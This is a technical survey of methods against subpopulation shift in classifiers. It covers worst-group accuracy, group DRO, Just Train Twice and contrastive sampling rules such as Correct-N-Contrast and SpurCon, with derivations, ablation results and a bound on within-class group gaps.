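# Contrastive sampling and invariance penalties as defences against subpopulation shift

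## Subpopulation shift and why average-error training fails rare groups

Subpopulation shift is a change between training and deployment in the proportions of the groups that make up the data, while the groups themselves stay the same. For example, a rural clinic and a large city hospital may treat the same diseases, with the same symptoms at the same ages, but see very different proportions of each kind of patient. Classifiers often perform poorly under such a shift because ordinary training minimizes the average error over the training set, and a small group contributes little to that average. If some property of the input correlates with the correct label in most of the training data, a model can rely on that property and score well, yet make nearly all of its mistakes on the few examples where the property is misleading.

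Contrastive sampling and invariance penalties are two defences against subpopulation shift. In contrastive training, a network learns to place some pairs of examples close together in its internal representation and other pairs far apart. Contrastive sampling means choosing those pairs so that the network cannot use the misleading property to tell correctly which pairs belong close together and which belong far apart. An invariance penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when the model's predictions, losses or features differ across subsets of the training data. Simpler methods only change how much each training example counts.

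### The mixture definition and the worst group

Most work in this area defines a group as all examples that share a class label and a value of a *spurious attribute*, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *core feature*, by contrast, stays informative about the label in every group. Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group $g$. The training data and the deployment data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

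$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g, \qquad P_{\text{deploy}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g.$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are non-negative, and each set sums to one. Anyone with group labels can compute $\alpha$ from the training set, but $\beta$ is unknown in advance. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition in a large comparison of methods, and *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it too.

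The definition assumes that, within each combination of group feature and label, the rest of the input has the same distribution before and after the shift, as Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) spell out in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*. Statisticians more often make one of two narrower assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Under *label shift*, only the class frequencies change, and each class looks the same as before. Cheng and colleagues argue that neither fits a medical dataset whose inputs include both age and symptoms, since a disease does not cause a patient's age and symptoms do not cause the disease. Their other example is a classifier for cows and camels. The share of cows standing on sand may change by any amount, provided that cows on sand look the same as they did in training.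 A new camera or an unfamiliar breed would break the assumption, and the mixture argument does not cover such cases.

Since $\beta$ is unknown, the natural aim is a model that does tolerably under every possible $\beta$. Let $R_g(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on group $g$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and putting all the weight on the worst group reaches that term exactly:

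$$\sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) \le \max_g R_g(f) \ \text{ for every } \beta, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \sup_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g R_g(f) = \max_g R_g(f).$$

Guarding against every mixture of groups therefore means minimizing the loss of the worst group, which is why researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, reach the same result by noting that a linear program attains its optimum at a vertex. They use groups because training for robustness to every distribution within some distance of the training data tends to produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases. A short list of groups, based on prior knowledge of what might mislead the model, keeps the worst cases realistic.

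### Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built for this problem. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection, labelled each as a waterbird or landbird, and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. The sizes of the two middle groups below follow approximately from these percentages.

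| Group | Training images | Classifier that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | right |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on about 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The same classifier is right on only half the validation and test images, because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in those sets.

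Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Sorted by group, this average is $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g$ as measured on the training set. The 56 waterbirds on land carry a weight of 1.2%, so a model that gets all of them wrong gives up very little.

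The problem takes another form in large neural networks, because they can fit the whole training set, including the minority images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network that classified every Waterbirds training image correctly but still got only 60% of the worst group right at test time. The training loss had vanished in all four groups, but how well the fit carried over to new images differed between groups, and 56 images are few to generalize from. Average test accuracy can also hide this failure. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy, so landbirds on land make up 73% of the figure.

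In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 (under 1%) show blond men, while 44% show non-blond women, 41% non-blond men and 14% blond women. Gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour, because guessing "blond" for every woman would be wrong for most women. A model can still learn the narrower shortcut that men are almost never blond.

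CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic, and toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic identities. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) evaluates models on 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, these groups overlap, since one comment can mention both women and Muslims.

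### How imbalance creates the correlation

The misleading correlation in these datasets comes from the group proportions themselves. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, work this out for a simple case. Let the label $Y$ and the spurious attribute $S$ each take the values $-1$ and $+1$. In one subpopulation, $P_1$, the attribute always equals the label. In the other, $P_2$, it is always the opposite. Both labels are equally common in each. Now mix the two, with a share $\rho$ from $P_1$, where $\rho$ is at least one half and below one. Both variables then have mean zero and variance one, so their correlation is just the expected value of their product:

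$$\mathrm{Corr}(S,Y) = \rho \cdot (+1) + (1-\rho)\cdot(-1) = 2\rho - 1.$$

A balanced mixture has correlation zero, and a 95% share gives 0.9. (Waterbirds comes out slightly lower, at about 0.87 by a direct calculation from the group sizes, because only 23% of its birds are waterbirds.)

Kim and colleagues then ask what average-loss training makes of this. Let $f_\rho$ be the model that minimizes $\rho R_1(f) + (1-\rho) R_2(f)$ over some fixed class of models, and suppose that the losses are finite and that the minimum exists. Write $D(\rho)$ for the gap under that model, the loss on $P_2$ minus the loss on $P_1$. Then

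$$D(\rho_1) \le D(\rho_2) \quad \text{whenever } \rho_1 < \rho_2.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the model $f_{\rho_1}$ does at least as well as $f_{\rho_2}$ at proportion $\rho_1$, and the reverse holds at $\rho_2$. Adding these two inequalities and collecting terms gives an inequality in $(\rho_2 - \rho_1)$ times the difference between the two gaps. If the two subpopulations also have equal loss when the mixture is balanced, the minority's loss stays at or above the majority's for every $\rho$, and the gap cannot shrink as $\rho$ grows.

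A model that uses only the attribute and is trained with logarithmic loss minimises its average loss by giving probability $\rho$, the majority's share of the training data, to the label that matches the attribute. Its loss is then $-\ln \rho$ on the majority and $-\ln(1-\rho)$ on the minority. The gap between them is $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which grows from zero when $\rho$ is 50% to 2.2 at 90% and 2.9 at 95%.

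The proposition rules out only a shrinking gap. The gap can stay at zero, and it does if the class contains a model with zero loss on both subpopulations. The result also applies only to exact minimizers of the expected loss, and a network that has memorized 56 images is not one. The direction of the effect agrees with simulations by Kim and colleagues. When the two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, a pretrained model for tabular data reached about 31% on the worst of four groups, against a mean of about 66%.

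For a model whose parameters no longer change, they also bound how far its average loss can move between training and deployment:

$$\left| R_{\text{deploy}} - R_{\text{train}} \right| \ \le \ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |\beta_g - \alpha_g| \ \cdot \ \Big(\max_g R_g - \min_g R_g\Big).$$

The background-only classifier reaches the limit. When the mixture shifts from 95/5 to 50/50, the sum is 0.45. The group errors are 0 and 1, so the error rate rises from 5% to 50%. The engineer cannot control $\beta$, so the only factor that training can reduce is the spread of losses between groups.

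### Four basic types of shift

Spurious correlation is the best-known way for group proportions to go wrong, but there are others. Yang and colleagues treat an input $x$ as made up of core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attributes $a$, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into factors:

$$P(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \;\cdot\; \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \;\cdot\; P(y).$$

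Yang and colleagues assume that the core factor is the same in training and in deployment. Bias can then enter through the attribute factor in the middle or through the class frequency $P(y)$. If the core features fully determined the label, the attribute factor would equal one, so an attribute can mislead only to the extent that the core features leave the label uncertain. Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic types of subpopulation shift.

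| Type | What is skewed in the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute is much more common with one label than its overall frequency would suggest | Chest X-rays in which the text font or the scanning position goes with the diagnosis |
| Attribute imbalance | Within a class, one attribute value is much rarer than another | MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs: only 1,521 of 206,175 pairs combine "the second sentence follows from the first" with a negation word |
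| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | CelebA, where about 15% of the training images show blond hair |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values never occur in training and do occur in deployment | NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes, in which the smallest group has no training images at all |

Real datasets mix these types of shift. Yang and colleagues found spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance in Waterbirds, and spurious correlation and class imbalance in CelebA. They classify CivilComments under attribute and class imbalance only, although Liu and colleagues present it as a case of spurious correlation. The disagreement affects the choice of method, because breaking the link between attribute and label will help little if the real problem is that toxic comments are scarce. Attribute generalization differs from the other types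 because a group has no training examples ($\alpha_g = 0$), so reweighting the training data cannot make up for its absence.

### Baselines: reweighting, group DRO and Just Train Twice

The oldest remedy is to give rare groups more weight in training. *Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by a weight for its group, usually the inverse of the group's share of the training set. In Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land would then weigh about 62 times as much as an image of a landbird on land. *Resampling* gets a similar effect by drawing examples from each group with equal probability. Both methods train the model for a deployment mixture in which all groups are equally common, but some groups may be harder to fit than others even at equal weight. Other weights may not solve this. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, training on some mixture of the groups always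 gives the lowest possible worst-group loss. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, they give a counterexample in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6 but the minimizer of any weighted average has a worst-case loss of 1.0.

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, aims at the worst group directly:

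$$\min_\theta \ \max_{g} \ \hat{R}_g(\theta),$$

where $\hat{R}_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in group $g$. Switching abruptly to whichever group is worst at the moment makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At every step it multiplies the weight of the sampled group by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, with $\eta$ a step size, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the parameters in proportion to the weight of that group. Groups with high loss gain influence until their loss falls. The method needs a group label for every training example and none at test time.

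Group DRO can't reduce the loss much further once a large network has near-zero loss on every training image, because the average loss and the highest group loss are then both near their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues found that it needs strong regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training set perfectly. They either stopped training early or raised the penalty on large parameter values far above its usual setting, by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds. Because small groups overfit more, they also proposed adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the landbirds on land.

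Group labels are expensive. For CivilComments someone would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, does without them on the training set. It trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of passes over the data and collects the set $E$ of training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the loss

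$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \;+\; \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

with $\lambda$ well above one. The limit on the first stage is essential, since a model that trained to the end might fit everything and leave $E$ empty. On Waterbirds the tuned values were 60 passes and $\lambda = 100$.

JTT assumes that a briefly trained model learns the easy shortcut first, so its mistakes are concentrated in the groups where the shortcut fails. These mistakes identify rare groups with high recall but rather low precision. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of $E$. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented, even though their background matches their label, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues replaced each example in $E$ with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy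 hardly changed, which suggests that JTT works as a rough form of group reweighting with guessed group labels.

JTT still needs group labels in the validation set to choose the number of passes and $\lambda$. When these were chosen by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped by more than 20 points. The labelled set can be small (119 images were enough on Waterbirds), but somebody has to know beforehand to label the background.

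## How contrastive sampling removes a spurious attribute

Contrastive sampling methods train the network with a loss that compares examples with each other. Whether this loss helps or harms a rare group depends on which examples it compares.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Most of these methods start from the loss that Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). An *encoder*, meaning all the layers before the final classification layer, turns each input into a vector, its *representation*. The method scales these vectors to length one, so the dot product of two vectors measures how similar they are. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Every example in a batch takes a turn as the *anchor*. The other examples of its class are its *positives*, and the examples of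 all other classes are its *negatives*. For anchor $i$ the loss is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \pi_{ip}, \qquad \pi_{ia} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}{\sum_{b \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_b/\tau)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the anchor's vector, $P(i)$ is the set of its positives, $|P(i)|$ is the number of positives, and $A(i)$ is everything in the batch except the anchor. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The values $\pi_{ia}$ are positive and sum to one over the batch, like probabilities, and are largest for the examples nearest the anchor. The loss is lowest when the positives share nearly all of this probability equally.

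Khosla and colleagues put two randomly altered copies of each image into the batch, so every anchor has at least one positive. They compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, the *projection head*, which they discard after training. They then classify images with a linear classifier on top of the frozen encoder.

The gradient shows what one training step does to the anchor:

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left[\sum_{p \in P(i)} \Big(\pi_{ip} - \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\Big) z_p \;+\; \sum_{n \in N(i)} \pi_{in}\, z_n\right],$$

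where $N(i)$ is the set of negatives. Training moves the vector against the gradient. Each negative therefore pushes the anchor away with weight $\pi_{in}$, and each positive pulls it closer with weight $1/|P(i)| - \pi_{ip}$. The total pull equals the total push, because the $\pi$ values sum to one. A positive that already holds more than its equal share even pushes the anchor away a little. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the net movement as a step towards the average of the positives, offset by a weighted average of all the examples.

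A *hard negative* is an example of another class that lies close to the anchor. Its weight grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor. At the temperature of 0.1 that Khosla and colleagues used, a negative with similarity 0.9 has about 55 times the weight of one with similarity 0.5. At a temperature of 1, it would have only 1.5 times the weight. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) derives the same pattern for losses with a single positive, where lowering the temperature concentrates the push on the anchor's nearest neighbours. Very low temperatures make training numerically unstable. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that the push from any one hard negative also shrinks as the batch grows and contains more positives, because all of them enter the same denominator.

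A *hard positive* is an example that shares the anchor's class but lies far from the anchor. Since every vector has length one, the pull from a positive can only rotate the anchor, and only the part of the pull perpendicular to the anchor does so. That part has size $\sqrt{1-(z_i \cdot z_p)^2}$, which is near zero when the positive points almost the same way as the anchor and near one when the two are almost perpendicular. Khosla and colleagues conclude that hard examples dominate training without a separate search for them.

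### Why choosing pairs by class alone fails

Consider a balanced set of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background matches the class in 95% of the images. Two random images of the same class have the same background if both match their class or neither does:

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905.$$

Two random images of different classes have different backgrounds as often as two random images of the same class have matching ones. A network that treats two images as the same class whenever their backgrounds look alike is therefore correct for about 90.5% of pairs.

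This shortcut lowers the loss a great deal. For an anchor with one positive and one negative, the loss simplifies to $\ln(1+e^{(s_n - s_p)/\tau})$, where $s_p$ and $s_n$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative. Suppose that the encoder reads only the background, and that two images on the same background are more similar, by some gap $d$, than two images on different backgrounds. Among random comparisons,

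- in 85.75% the positive shares the anchor's background and the negative does not, so the background helps;
- in 9.5% the positive and the negative have the same background as each other, so it makes no difference;
- in 4.75% the negative shares the anchor's background and the positive does not, so it misleads.

An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The best background-only encoder, with a gap of about $2.9\tau$, reduces the loss to 0.25. An encoder that recognized the birds could reduce it almost to zero, so relying on the background does not minimize the loss. But it still achieves nearly two thirds of the possible reduction, and the background is often much easier to learn. In comparisons where the background is misleading, the anchor comes from a minority group 95% of the time. Once the encoder has learned the background, a waterbird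 on land becomes a hard positive for a waterbird on water and produces a large gradient, but few comparisons contain such a pair.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, prove a related result for an idealized biased dataset, where each class is linked equally strongly to its own attribute value. The supervised contrastive loss falls as the representations carry more information about the attribute. Information about the class also lowers the loss, and the encoder cannot tell the two apart, so it learns both. Park and colleagues also note that majority groups have more weight in the total loss because they supply more anchors and more positives.

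Class-only sampling does as badly in practice as this reasoning suggests. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) tried it on Waterbirds and reached a worst-group accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training.

### The sampling rule of Correct-N-Contrast

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, selects positives with the anchor's class but a different attribute value, and negatives with the anchor's attribute value but a different class. It estimates the attribute from the predictions of an ordinary ERM model, so it needs no attribute labels for the training images.

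If the anchor is a waterbird on water, its positives are waterbirds on land and its negatives are landbirds on water. An encoder that used only the background would match the anchor with the negatives every time. In the one-positive, one-negative example, its loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{d/\tau})$, which is at least $\ln 2$ and rises with $d$. Such an encoder minimises its loss by ignoring the background and giving every image the same vector.

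The encoder can't lower the loss by using the background in reverse either, placing images on the same background further apart than images on different backgrounds. The same network processes both images of a pair, so if it uses only the background, two images on the same background get identical vectors and a similarity of 1, the highest possible value. To get the loss below $\ln 2$, the encoder has to use something that the anchor shares with the positives and not with the negatives, which in this dataset is the bird.

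CNC never pairs two images from the same group, or two images that differ in both class and background. These pairs are easy for an encoder that relies on the background, and they are by far the most common in a 95% dataset. The remaining pairs are hard positives and hard negatives for such an encoder, so they produce large gradients.

### The training procedure

Training runs in two stages, and the second stage repeats steps 2 to 5 for each batch.

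1. Train an ERM model, with early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters so that it cannot memorize the labels. Record its prediction for every training image. On Waterbirds, the prediction "waterbird" serves as a guess that the background is water.
2. Start a new network with the same architecture. Pick an anchor that the ERM model classified correctly, together with $M-1$ further images that have the same class and the same prediction.
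3. Pick $M$ positives with the anchor's class and a different prediction, and $N$ negatives with a different class and the anchor's prediction.
4. Swap the roles. The first positive becomes a second anchor, the $M$ images from step 2 become its positives, and it receives $N$ negatives of its own by the same rule.
5. Add up the contrastive losses of both anchors, combine the sum with a classification loss, and update the network.

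The swap in step 4 makes the batch *two-sided*. If the first anchor is a waterbird on water, the second is a waterbird on land, with waterbirds on water as positives and landbirds on land as negatives. The batch then contains all four groups and trains the encoder on the comparison in both directions.

The combined objective in step 5 is

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{cross-entropy}},$$

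where *cross-entropy* is the usual loss for classification and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. The contrastive part updates only the encoder. The cross-entropy part updates the encoder and the final layer, and it averages over every image in the batch.

This average also rebalances the groups, much as resampling does. If $M$ equals $N$ and the guessed attributes are right, each group fills a quarter of the batch, whereas waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set. Some of CNC's benefit may come from this rebalancing alone.

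### What the ablations found

Zhang and colleagues relaxed the parts of the rule one at a time to see which ones matter. In the two middle rows below, the positives still follow the CNC rule and only the negatives change. All figures are percentages.

| How the method picks examples | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3 | 96.8 | 61.5 | 90.4 |
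| Negatives from any other class | 82.2 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Negatives with the same ERM prediction, any class | 86.1 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 88.2 |
| Full CNC rule | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds comes from the positives. If they always differ from the anchor in background, the background cannot help in any comparison, even when the negatives come from any other class. In a balanced 95% dataset with two-sided batches, it would mislead in half of the comparisons and make no difference in the other half. Also restricting the negatives to examples that share the anchor's background makes it mislead in every comparison.

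Choosing negatives that share the anchor's prediction, whatever their class, worked better than this on Waterbirds but worse on CelebA. Some of these negatives belong to the anchor's own class, so the loss pushes apart images the classifier needs to keep together. The CelebA result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Only the full rule did well on both datasets.

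Zhang and colleagues also estimated the *mutual information* between the representations and the attribute, which is zero when the representations contain no information about the attribute. On Waterbirds it fell from 0.484 with class-only sampling to 0.002 with the full rule. On CelebA it fell from 0.322 to 0.145, so the representations still contained a good deal of information about gender even though worst-group accuracy rose by 27 points.

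Average accuracy on Waterbirds dropped by almost six points between the first and last rows. The average consists mostly of majority images, in which the background is a useful clue to the class, so a model that stops using the background loses some accuracy on them.

Changing other parts of the design also lowered accuracy. All these figures are worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where the default design reached 88.5%.

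- **Projection head: 82.4%.** In ordinary contrastive learning the head lets the encoder keep information that the loss would otherwise remove. CNC is meant to remove information about the attribute from the encoder itself, so it applies the loss directly to the encoder's output.
- **One-sided batches: 85.2%.** The standard deviation over three runs was 3.6 points, larger than the drop itself, so this is weak evidence for the swap.
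- **Separate training of encoder and classifier: 84.0%.** In this version the contrastive loss trains the encoder first, and cross-entropy then trains only the final layer. When Zhang and colleagues let the second phase update the encoder too, it undid the contrastive training, and the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became about as large as with ERM.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what the negatives contribute by keeping the batches but replacing the contrastive loss with the plain distance between anchors and positives. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy barely changed, at 88.9%, but average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.3%. On CelebA both fell, to 85.9% and 82.3%. Pulling the groups of a class together was enough to maintain worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and the negatives kept the classes apart.

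None of these tests fully separates the effect of the comparisons from the effect of balanced batches, because changing the sampling rule also changes the images in the cross-entropy average. The test that comes closest varies $\lambda$, which changes the weight of the contrastive loss but not the sampling. Zhang and colleagues did this on coloured digits, with 99.5% of the training images in the colour associated with their class. Worst-group accuracy was 70.4% at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 77.4% at $\lambda = 0.8$, with standard deviations between two and three points. This suggests that the contrastive loss improves worst-group accuracy beyond the effect of balanced batches, although the runs did not include $\lambda = 0$.

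### Conditional contrastive learning

A gentler way to remove an attribute's influence is to hold it constant. In *Conditional Contrastive Learning*, Tsai, Ma and colleagues (2021) use only examples that share one attribute value in each update, then switch to another value for the next. Training is *self-supervised*, meaning it uses no class labels. The positive is a second view of the anchor, such as another crop of the same image, and the negatives are other examples with the same attribute value.

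Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, write this as a loss over a batch of $b$ examples. With $a$ for the attribute value and $z_1'$ for the second view of the anchor, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_1,\dots,x_b \mid a}\left[-\ln \frac{\exp(z_1 \cdot z_1'/\tau)}{\exp(z_1 \cdot z_1'/\tau) + \sum_{i=2}^{b}\exp(z_1 \cdot z_i/\tau)}\right].$$

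Tsai and colleagues show that minimizing a loss of this kind maximizes a lower bound on the *conditional mutual information* between the two views. This quantity measures how much information one view gives about the other once the attribute is known, so encoding the attribute does not increase it.

Conditional sampling also does not penalise the encoder for representing the attribute, and in this respect it is weaker than CNC. If every image in the batch is on water, a background-only encoder has a loss of $\ln 2$ in the two-example case for any gap $d$, so the loss neither rewards learning the background nor penalises it. The method also never pulls waterbirds on land towards waterbirds on water, because those images never appear in the same batch.

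The speech experiments of Tsai and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained encoders on 100 hours of recordings from 251 speakers, then trained a linear classifier to recognize the speaker from the representations. Its accuracy was 93.4% with ordinary contrastive learning and 71.2% when each update used recordings of only one speaker. Random guessing would be right about 0.4% of the time, so the classifier could still usually identify the speaker. Accuracy at recognizing speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.3%.

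Conditioning helped more when the attribute was the source of the data. Tsai and colleagues trained one encoder on a mixture of three image collections. With ordinary negatives, an encoder can tell many images apart just by the look of their collections. When each update used images from only one collection, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, and from 50.4% to 57.5% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

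*An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes fairness work that applies the rule to protected attributes such as gender. *Conditional Contrastive Learning with Kernel* (2022) identifies sampling as the common technical difficulty, since each update needs several examples with the same attribute value, such as photographs with a blue sky. The method also requires attribute labels, which large unlabelled collections seldom have. Zhu and colleagues replace the labels with the speed at which the encoder learns each example, and sample slowly learned examples more often. Their version changes how often an example appears but no longer controls which examples are contrasted with each other, so it is closer to reweighting. Tsai and colleagues warn that accuracy may suffer if the chosen attribute also carries information that the task needs.

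### Rules that keep more of the pairs

CNC discards most of the available pairs. Park and colleagues' fair supervised contrastive loss keeps every example of the anchor's class as a positive and restricts only the negatives, which must share the anchor's attribute value and differ in class. The attribute can't distinguish the positive from the negatives if the positive also has that value, and is misleading, as in CNC, if the positive has another. It therefore never helps, but in a 95% dataset it is misleading in only 9.5% of comparisons. A second version of the loss averages within each group before summing across groups, so that majority groups no longer dominate.

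A newer rule keeps all the pairs and gives them different weights. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, designed it for medical images, where a chest tube or a ruler next to a mole may go with the diagnosis. They sort the positives by attribute and by a further piece of information, an identity such as the patient number:

- same patient, same class, different attribute value: weight 4;
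- same patient, same class, same attribute value: weight 2;
- same class, different patient: weight 1.

The loss averages over the positives of each kind before it applies the weights, so a kind's rarity does not reduce its influence. The negatives are all examples of other classes, as in the original supervised contrastive loss. The identity makes the comparison more precise, because two scans of one patient with the same condition, one with a chest tube and one without, differ in little besides the tube. For Waterbirds, Nadir and colleagues use the bird species as the identity. Without identity information, the rule uses only class and attribute.

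The table below applies each rule to the balanced 95% dataset, with random anchors and one positive and one negative per comparison. In the SpurCon figures, each comparison counts in proportion to its weight, and every anchor is assumed to have positives of all three kinds.

| Rule | Positives | Negatives | Background helps | Makes no difference | Misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class only | Same class | Other class | 86% | 9% | 5% |
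| SpurCon | Same class, weighted 4:2:1 | Other class | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Conditional | Another view of the anchor | Same attribute value | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fair supervised contrastive loss | Same class | Other class, same attribute value | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| CNC | Same class, other attribute value | Other class, same attribute value | 0% | 0% | 100% |

By this count, SpurCon weakens the incentive to use the background but does not remove it, because most negatives still differ from the anchor in background. It may still work because it trains only a small network on top of a large, frozen pretrained encoder, which probably already represents the features needed to recognize the bird.

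The weights affect worst-group accuracy. Nadir and colleagues tested them on an artificial dataset with the same proportions as the example above. Its images show shapes with one or two holes on striped or dotted backgrounds, and the background matches the class in 95% of training images. Worst-group accuracy was 61.2% with class-only sampling and 60.3% with equal weights for the three kinds of positives. Raising only the weight of positives with a different background increased it to 78.5%, and using the full ordering of weights increased it to 80.7%.

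The exact ratio seems to matter little. On a dataset of skin lesions, weights of 4, 2 and 1 gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 67.5%. When Nadir and colleagues raised the first weight to 50,000, which almost eliminates the other positives wherever the first kind is present, they got 67.7%. This somewhat supports CNC's decision to drop positives with the anchor's own attribute value, since keeping them brought no measurable gain here.

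On Waterbirds, SpurCon reached 87.1% accuracy on the worst group. A simple classifier on the same frozen encoder reached 58.1%, or 79.4% when Nadir and colleagues weighted its training examples by the inverse of group size. Reweighting alone therefore accounts for about 21 of the 29 points gained. Nadir and colleagues did not report class-only contrastive training on Waterbirds, so it is unclear how much of the other eight points comes from the choice of pairs.

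## Why pulling groups together within a class can lower worst-group error

A linear final layer computes its scores from the encoder's vectors. If the encoder gives waterbirds on land nearly the same vectors as waterbirds on water, the final layer gives both groups nearly the same scores, so it should do about as well on the rare group as on the common one. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to bound how far the worst group of a class can fall behind the class average.

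### The alignment loss

The bound depends on the average distance between the vectors of two groups. Let $G$ and $G'$ be the training examples of two groups that share a class label but not an attribute value, let $n_g$ and $n_{g'}$ be their sizes, and let $f$ be the encoder. The *alignment loss* between the two groups is

$$\hat{L}_{\text{align}}(g,g') = \frac{1}{n_g\, n_{g'}} \sum_{x \in G}\;\sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert .$$

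The sum covers every pair with one image from each group, or about 59,000 pairs for the two waterbird groups. If a class has more than two groups, its alignment loss $\hat{L}_{\text{align}}(y)$ is the largest value over all pairs of groups.

The average covers all pairs, so it also includes the spread within each group. Suppose half of each group's vectors lie at one point and the other half at a second point, a distance of 1 away. The two groups then have the same distribution of vectors, so any classifier using those vectors has the same error rate on both, but their alignment loss is 0.5. The loss is zero only if every image in the class has the same vector.

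### A bound on the gap within a class

Write $R_g$ for the expected loss on group $g$, $\mathcal{G}_y$ for the set of groups with label $y$, and $\bar{R}_y$ for the average loss on class $y$, in which each group counts by its share of the class. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training examples,

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_y} R_g - \bar{R}_y \;\le\; B\,C_1\,\hat{L}_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}_y} C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(|\mathcal{G}_y|/\delta)}{n_g}} .$$

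The three constants describe the classifier and the loss:

- $B$ is a limit on the weight matrix $W$ of the final layer, which may lengthen a vector by a factor of $B$ at most.
- $C_1$ is the *Lipschitz constant* of the loss. If the classifier's scores move by a distance $d$, the loss changes by at most $C_1 d$. For cross-entropy, $C_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$.
- $C_2$ is the highest value that the loss can take. Cross-entropy has no highest value, so the theorem covers it only if something limits the scores.

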